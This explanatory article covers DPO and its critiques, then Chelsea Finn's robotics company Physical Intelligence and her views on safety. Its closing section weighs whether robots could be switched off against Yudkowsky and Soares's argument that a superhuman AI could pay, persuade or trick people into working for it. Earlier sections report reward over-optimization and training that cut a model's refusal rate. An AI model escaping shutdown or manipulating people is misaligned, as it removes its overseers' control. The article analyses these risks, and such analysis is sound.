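In the first test, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the opening words of a film review so that the review was positive, with an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human judges. DPO achieved the highest reward at every distance from the reference model, beating even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores. Since DPO and PPO have the same objective here, DPO's advantage must come from easier optimisation.

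GPT-4 compared human-written summaries of Reddit posts with summaries from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J trained with each method. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both with the least random word choice. PPO got much worse as word choice became more random, while DPO declined less. Fine-tuning only on the preferred summaries barely helped. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

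The dialogue test used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's set of 170,000 conversations. DPO did about as well as or better than "best of 128", in which a model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks one. This is the weakest of the comparisons with RLHF because the researchers used best of 128 as a substitute for PPO. The public PPO model they tried never beat the untuned Pythia model.

Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against people's on the Reddit summaries. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a person on 67% of these pairs, about as often as two people agreed with each other (65%). But DPO won 54% of GPT-4's comparisons when the prompt asked for a concise summary and only 47% when it didn't, because GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries. Since rewording the prompt can change the winner, the gap between 61% and 57% deserves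 little weight. The safer conclusion is that DPO roughly matched PPO with far less computation.

### Objections and replies

DPO spread quickly and drew criticism just as fast. In early 2024, nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models had used DPO in their training (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*).

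Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the penalty for moving away from the reference model can lose its effect. If everyone prefers one answer, Bradley–Terry requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal model never gives the other answer, however large β is. Small samples are often unanimous even when people in general disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. Ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward model tends to underfit, which keeps the scores finite.

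Their alternative, IPO, gives the gap between the two log-ratios a target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. In the example above, training would widen the gap from 3 to 5 and stop there, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that models trained with IPO, like those trained with DPO, can still drift without limit from the reference model when the comparisons cover too few of the possible answers.

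Training often makes even the preferred answer less likely. The loss allows this, as the −4 and −7 example shows, and the lost probability moves to other answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar representations inside the network, so that making one less likely does the same to the other. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop in refusals.

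In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) in Finn's group attribute the decline to the choice of reference model. That model has usually already trained on the preferred answers, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. In a later experiment by the group, summaries at first improved as this probability fell, which suggests that a falling probability isn't always a bad sign. These findings don't address the refusals, where what matters is which answers become more likely.

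DPO also makes models wordy. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet Park and colleagues found that DPO models wrote answers about twice as long. They corrected this by adding α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the margin, where |y| is an answer's length. A pair with a longer preferred answer starts with a bigger margin, so the model learns less from it. At equal length, the corrected models' win rates were up to about 20% better on dialogue and 15% better on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a different correction that shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

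Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made the broadest challenge in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which compared DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tried an iterated DPO, which trains in rounds on the model's own new answers. The table shows some of their results, with helpfulness measured relative to an existing model and a dash where they didn't run the test.

| Test | Before | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
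|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness, same models | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory coding problems (APPS), Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Contest problems (CodeContests), Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Iterated DPO fixes the safety score but not the helpfulness or code scores. For the safety test, it also needs a reward model to label the new answers, so it loses some of DPO's simplicity. The gap between PPO and DPO was smaller on ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time, DPO's 30%, and neither in the rest.

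PPO needed careful tuning to beat DPO. With small batches and without two other refinements, PPO training lowered the model's score on the introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Well-tuned PPO is probably the better method, especially for code, but a team without the time or expertise to tune it could easily do better with DPO.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

In RLHF, the reward model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this well-known failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the 2023 DPO paper reported a slight decline in dialogue quality late in training and left open whether this was the same problem.

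For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu, Finn and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, each at seven values of β. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. Win rates fell most for the 1-billion-parameter model and hardly at all for the largest model trained with IPO.

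The win rates roughly followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF,

$$R = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where a and b are constants to fit. It peaks at d = e^{a/b − 1}, after which more training does harm. A plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the hump. Correcting for length didn't remove the hump and may have made it worse. There was also no easy warning sign, because within a given model size neither the training loss nor the accuracy on the comparisons tracked the quality of the summaries.

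Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that very different models can fit the comparisons equally well. Suppose one person prefers y₁ to y₂ and another prefers y₂ to y₁. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the two answers are equally likely. A model that gives each half the time satisfies this, and so does one that almost always gives a third answer that nobody has judged. Xu and colleagues built a similar example and pointed out that PPO is safer here because it generates new answers during training, so the penalty applies to whatever the model has started to write.

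This study gives an unusually frank account of a method from the same group, and its main finding is convincing because it holds for three loss functions and three model sizes. It doesn't cover models above 7 billion parameters, and the trend with size suggests that larger ones might be less affected.

### DPO in 2026

Recent accounts still include DPO in post-training, the stage after pretraining. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical ingredients. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, puts preference training with RLHF or DPO after supervised fine-tuning and before a final stage of reinforcement learning. DPO still appeals because it needs less computation, since it generates no new answers during training, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes. It has many variants, including KTO, which doesn't need answers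 in pairs. None has proved clearly best, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that practitioners lack clear guidance on which to choose.

The final stage of training now mostly uses rewards that a program assigns by checking, for example, whether a maths answer is correct or code passes its tests. *PaperGym* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to training models to reason. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the objective as a reward of 0 or 1, minus β times the KL penalty, which is the RLHF objective with a checking program in place of the reward model. The developers of Mellum 2 went straight from supervised fine-tuning to this kind of reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had a clear automatic check, so they could avoid the noise of a reward model.

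Checkable rewards have therefore taken over most clearly in maths and code, and Xu and colleagues had found DPO weakest in code. No program can check whether a reply is tactful or a summary is good, so human comparisons remain useful for those tasks. It is unclear how many of the leading model families still include a DPO stage, because general accounts of post-training describe typical recipes and Mellum 2 is only one model.

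DPO contributes to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, by fitting a model to recorded preferences with little compute. It does not check whether those preferences are right. *Large Language Models* lists the narrow range of people who supply the comparisons as a limit of RLHF, and DPO trains on the same kind of data. The safety dataset that Xu and colleagues used includes pairs in which both answers are unsafe, and DPO still treats one of them as the preferred answer. When the researchers removed those pairs without changing the algorithm, the share of safe answers rose from 71.8% to 80.8%.

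## General-purpose robots and Finn's views on safety, 2024 to 2026

DPO starts from a language model already trained on much of the internet. Nobody has a comparable record of the motor commands for tasks like folding a shirt, so robotics researchers mostly have to collect their own data. Physical Intelligence, the San Francisco company that Finn co-founded in 2024, is trying to collect enough to train one model for many robots.

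Her co-founders include Karol Hausman, the chief executive, who came from Google DeepMind; Levine, her co-author on MAML; and Lachy Groom, a former executive at the payments company Stripe. In a March 2025 interview on the podcast No Priors, *The Robotics Revolution, with Physical Intelligence’s Cofounder Chelsea Finn*, Finn said she was on leave from Stanford but still advising students. In August 2026, her Stanford homepage listed her posts at both Stanford and the company. That month, she told TIME that the company aimed to build a model for "any task in any environment on any robot." She told No Priors that earlier robotics companies had tended to get stuck in the single application they started with.

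The latest Physical Intelligence funding round that an investor has discussed publicly was in November 2025. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) reported that the company raised $600 million, and The Robot Report quotes partners at CapitalG, the Alphabet fund that led the round. Later figures come from unnamed sources. Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) cites Bloomberg reports that the company raised money at an $11.5 billion valuation earlier in 2026 and was in talks in October to raise at least $1 billion more.

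### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) traces the design to RT-2, a 2023 Google model that Finn worked on. Google took a model that already handled pictures and text and trained it further on more than 130,000 demonstrations, which people had recorded over 17 months by steering 13 robots remotely.

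In one test, researchers instructed RT-2 to move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. The model received this instruction and a camera image, and output a short string of numbers. Three of them set the gripper's position, three set its angle and one set how far it should open. The robot moved a few inches and sent a new image, and the cycle repeated until the can reached the photo. The robot demonstrations contained nothing about Taylor Swift, so the model had to combine movements from them with what it had learned from the internet.

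Physical Intelligence's models produce a whole sequence of movements at a time. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a company paper that Finn co-authored, describes the π0.6 model, which joins a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to an "action expert" with 860 million parameters. The model first writes the next sub-task in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup". The action expert then sets joint and gripper positions 50 times a second.

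The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. In training, the researchers blend a recorded movement a with random noise ω,

$$a^{\eta} = \eta\, a + (1-\eta)\,\omega,$$

and the expert learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. When the robot has to act, the expert starts from pure noise (η = 0) and removes it in steps until a usable movement is left.

The demonstrations come from people who hold a pair of lightweight arms and control the robot like a puppet. Finn has peeled a hard-boiled egg this way, using a robot with two pincers and no sense of touch. Fairly simple hardware can already do delicate work when a person controls it, so the main thing missing is the model.

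Physical Intelligence announced its first model, π0, in October 2024. It could fold laundry, clear tables and build a cardboard box, but its data came from only three buildings and it rarely worked anywhere new. In *Teaching Robots How to Do Everything* (What's Your Problem?, 2025), Finn recalled that during development the robot went at least two months without managing to flatten and fold a crumpled shirt. The breakthrough came when the team ended the training with selected demonstrations that all followed the same strategy.

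The next model, π0.5, was meant to handle distribution shift. The team collected data in about a hundred rooms, then tested the robot in homes it had never been in, where it had to tidy beds, wipe up spills and put dishes in the sink. Only 2% of the training data came from mobile robots, and the rest came from other robots and sources such as the internet. Finn put the average success rate in the company's tests at around 80%. A cutting board lying flat on a counter was a typical problem, because the robot had to slide it to the edge or get a finger underneath to pick it up.

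### How π\*0.6 learns from practice

A model that only imitates people has trouble getting much beyond this, because a small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where a bigger mistake is more likely. Long tasks make this worse. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and a fifty-step task only 61% of the time.

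Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), the company's announcement of the model, compares its training method, Recap, to coaching and practice. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong. These corrections teach the model how to recover from mistakes it actually makes. But even experts intervene inconsistently, and they can't teach fine details such as speed, so the model also has to learn from its own attempts.

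The difficulty is that a failure often has an early cause. A robot making espresso may fail to fit the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into the machine because it picked it up at the wrong angle. Recap finds such moments with a second network, the value function, which estimates from the camera images how the attempt is going. It trains on a simple reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

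where C_fail is a large number. For an attempt that is going well, the value V is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a movement compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function had expected:

$$A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V_{t+N} - V_t.$$

Suppose the value function expects 100 more steps, so V is −100. Ten steps later it expects 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot has gained ten steps on the forecast. If it instead grasps the portafilter badly and the forecast becomes 130 steps, the advantage is −10 − 130 + 100 = −40. The bad grasp gets a low mark even though the failure comes later. (The real system rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0, since some tasks take much longer than others.)

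Recap then trains the robot model on all the data, good and bad, with a text label added to each movement. Movements whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. At run time, the robot receives the positive label and produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

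This has a close connection to DPO. In DPO's derivation, the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Recap uses a related formula in which the factor is the probability p(I | a, o) that movement a in situation o counts as an improvement, I. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\; p(I \mid a, o) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o).$$

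The right-hand side is what the model learns to produce when it is given the positive label. Recap thus avoids PPO, which needs the probability of each movement, because flow matching doesn't readily provide it. But Recap brings back the separate scoring network that DPO got rid of, because robots have to learn which of the many movements in an attempt helped, and a label for the whole attempt doesn't show that directly.

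Amin and colleagues tested the method on a fixed station with two arms. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability.

| Task | Time limit | Success rate after Recap | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% | Up 50% over two rounds |
| Fold varied laundry (scored on button-up shirts) | 500 seconds | Below 90% | More than doubled |
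| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Build, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | About 90% for building and for labelling | Doubled over two rounds |

On varied laundry and espresso, failures also fell by about half. The comparison is with a version already trained on demonstrations of the same task, so the gains come from the practice data. In the T-shirt test, each round used 300 attempts and no human corrections. Each round of box building used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and throughput fell after the first round, then rose.

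In a separate test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier version often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that Recap can remove a known fault, but the test covered only one shirt in one starting position. With the same data, PPO and another standard method barely improved on the model trained on demonstrations.

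Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests itself. The long demonstrations are impressive, including 59 chocolate boxes built and labelled in a working factory, but they are selected examples. The company's paper reports that the robot made espresso for 13 hours, while its announcement gives 5:30am to 11:30pm, which is 18 hours. People still had to label the attempts, step in and reset the scene.

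### One model for many robots

Each of those results came from a version of π\*0.6 specialised for one task, which falls short of the company's aim. Its next main model, π0.7, followed in April 2026. The company claimed in TIME that π0.7 matched the specialised models at laundry, espresso and boxes while following new instructions in unfamiliar settings. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes another company test, in which π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller ones. It had used the industrial arms for other tasks, so it had to combine two skills it had learned separately.

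Results from paying customers' sites are a useful check, although they also come from interested parties. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two partners. Ultra, which packs online orders, ran π0.6 for a full warehouse shift at 96.4% autonomy, with a remote team ready to step in. If that figure is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave, which folds laundry, halved human interventions per load by adding its own data to the model's pretraining.

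On October 13, 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that developers upload data and fine-tune a model on the company's computers. The model usually runs there too and sends commands to the robot over the internet. One customer uses the models in an unoccupied wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah. Some early users had trouble with their network connections.

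Reliability is still the main obstacle. Finn named 99% as the target in June 2025, and in August 2026 she told TIME that reaching it was "not a solved problem." A café robot making 100 drinks a day would ruin ten of them at 90% reliability and one at 99%.

### Methods for keeping robots safe

Recap's reward counts steps and failures but has no separate term for danger, so a risky shortcut could score well if the person labelling the attempt accepted the result. Finn had earlier helped develop a method that treats safety separately. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot two policies, or sets of learned behaviour. The task policy carries out the job, and the recovery policy takes over when a safety violation, such as hitting an obstacle, looks likely.

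A third network makes that prediction. It estimates the risk of taking action a in situation s as

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

where c is 1 if a violation is happening and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a number below 1 that gives distant dangers less weight. Take γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. A certain collision five steps away has a risk of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps the risk is 0.26, and the task policy keeps control. The risk network first learns from recorded violations, which spares the robot from having to cause all of them itself.

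Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five others in six simulated settings and on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. Its ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation and three times better on the real robot. The method doesn't guarantee safety, however. The robot still committed violations while learning, and someone had to define what counted as a violation and supply examples.

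Finn also co-authored *AutoRT* (2024), a paper on a Google DeepMind system that used language models to propose tasks for a fleet of robots and check them against a written "robot constitution". Its rules, partly based on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, forbade harming people and ruled out tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical devices.

### What Finn has said about risk

Finn made her fullest public comments on safety in the June 2025 What's Your Problem? interview. She accepted that robots pose physical risks, but thought these were smaller than the risks of self-driving cars and easier to reduce with software and hardware precautions. That seems right for a slow arm folding shirts on a table, but less clearly so for a wheel loader, which an outside company now runs on her company's models.

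In March she had pointed out that a person usually sees a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but nobody checks each arm position before a robot moves. She wanted ways for people and robots to work together so that mistakes would do less damage.

On misuse, Finn said that there would always be dual-use concerns but that the benefits outweighed them. The benefits she mentioned were helping older people stay independent and replacing abusive labour. She gave no examples of harmful uses and didn't explain how she had weighed the harms against the benefits.

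Finn also said she hates it when people treat robots as human-like, because it misleads them about what a robot can do. If a person can do a backflip, we can safely assume they can also fold a shirt, but a robot that does backflips may be unable to fold anything. Even a robot that folds a shirt on one table may fail on another. Her point is supported by π0, which folded laundry well in familiar rooms and poorly elsewhere.

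Finn favored openness mostly because she thought it would help the field progress. Physical Intelligence released π0's weights in February 2025 and has given robot designs to hardware companies. She told No Priors that the field was just beginning, and that by the time far better models arrived, the world would need sturdier robots and more people with the right skills. Openness also helps with hiring, since good researchers want credit for their work. She worried less about competitors than about the possibility that "no one will solve the problem."

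Ken Goldberg of Berkeley, a co-author of *Recovery RL*, shared that worry. He told Brumfiel (2025), in *ChatGPT can help write an essay*, that at the current rate it would take 100,000 years to collect as much robot data as chatbots had. Progress since then makes this estimate look too pessimistic as a guide to what robots can do, because newer models get much of their knowledge from the internet and from practice.

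None of these reasons concerns misuse, even though Finn had worked on that problem in *Self-Destructing Models*. The company has more control with the October 2026 service than when it releases weights, because it can stop running a model for a customer who misuses it.

### Could a robot simply be switched off?

An interviewer asked Finn whether she shared the fears of many language-model researchers. She said she works with robots a lot and doesn't "see a world in which they will be taking over in any way." She said that throwing water on one of the current robots would disable it, then added that a more waterproof version was on its way. The interviewer took this to mean that people can turn the robots off, and she agreed.

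This is convincing as a claim about the robots of 2025, but disabling a robot's body does not stop the model that controls it. In one demonstration, even π0 was too large to fit on the robot and ran on a workstation in the same apartment. A model running in a data centre can control many robots, and soaking one leaves the others working. The operator would have to notice that something was wrong, then stop the model or cut the connection.

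The fears the interviewer raised also concern software that may have no body. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that a superhuman AI wouldn't need robots to begin with, because it could use the internet to pay, persuade or trick people into doing physical work for it. If they are right, how easily a robot breaks is weak evidence about the danger.

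The best reply on Finn's side is that she was talking about robots, and her company's models are a different kind of system. They turn images and an instruction into a robot's next few movements. They don't manage money, write to strangers or copy themselves to other computers, and a robot that ruins one espresso in ten would be of little use to software that did. Running the models in the cloud also adds an off switch, because cutting the connection stops new commands from reaching the robot.

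That reply works for the robot models, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about other software. It also gets weaker as robots improve. Physical Intelligence builds its models on vision-language models and designs them to follow written instructions, which another program could write as easily as a person. If the company reaches its goal of models that can make any robot do any task, the safety of those robots will depend heavily on who or what gives them instructions.
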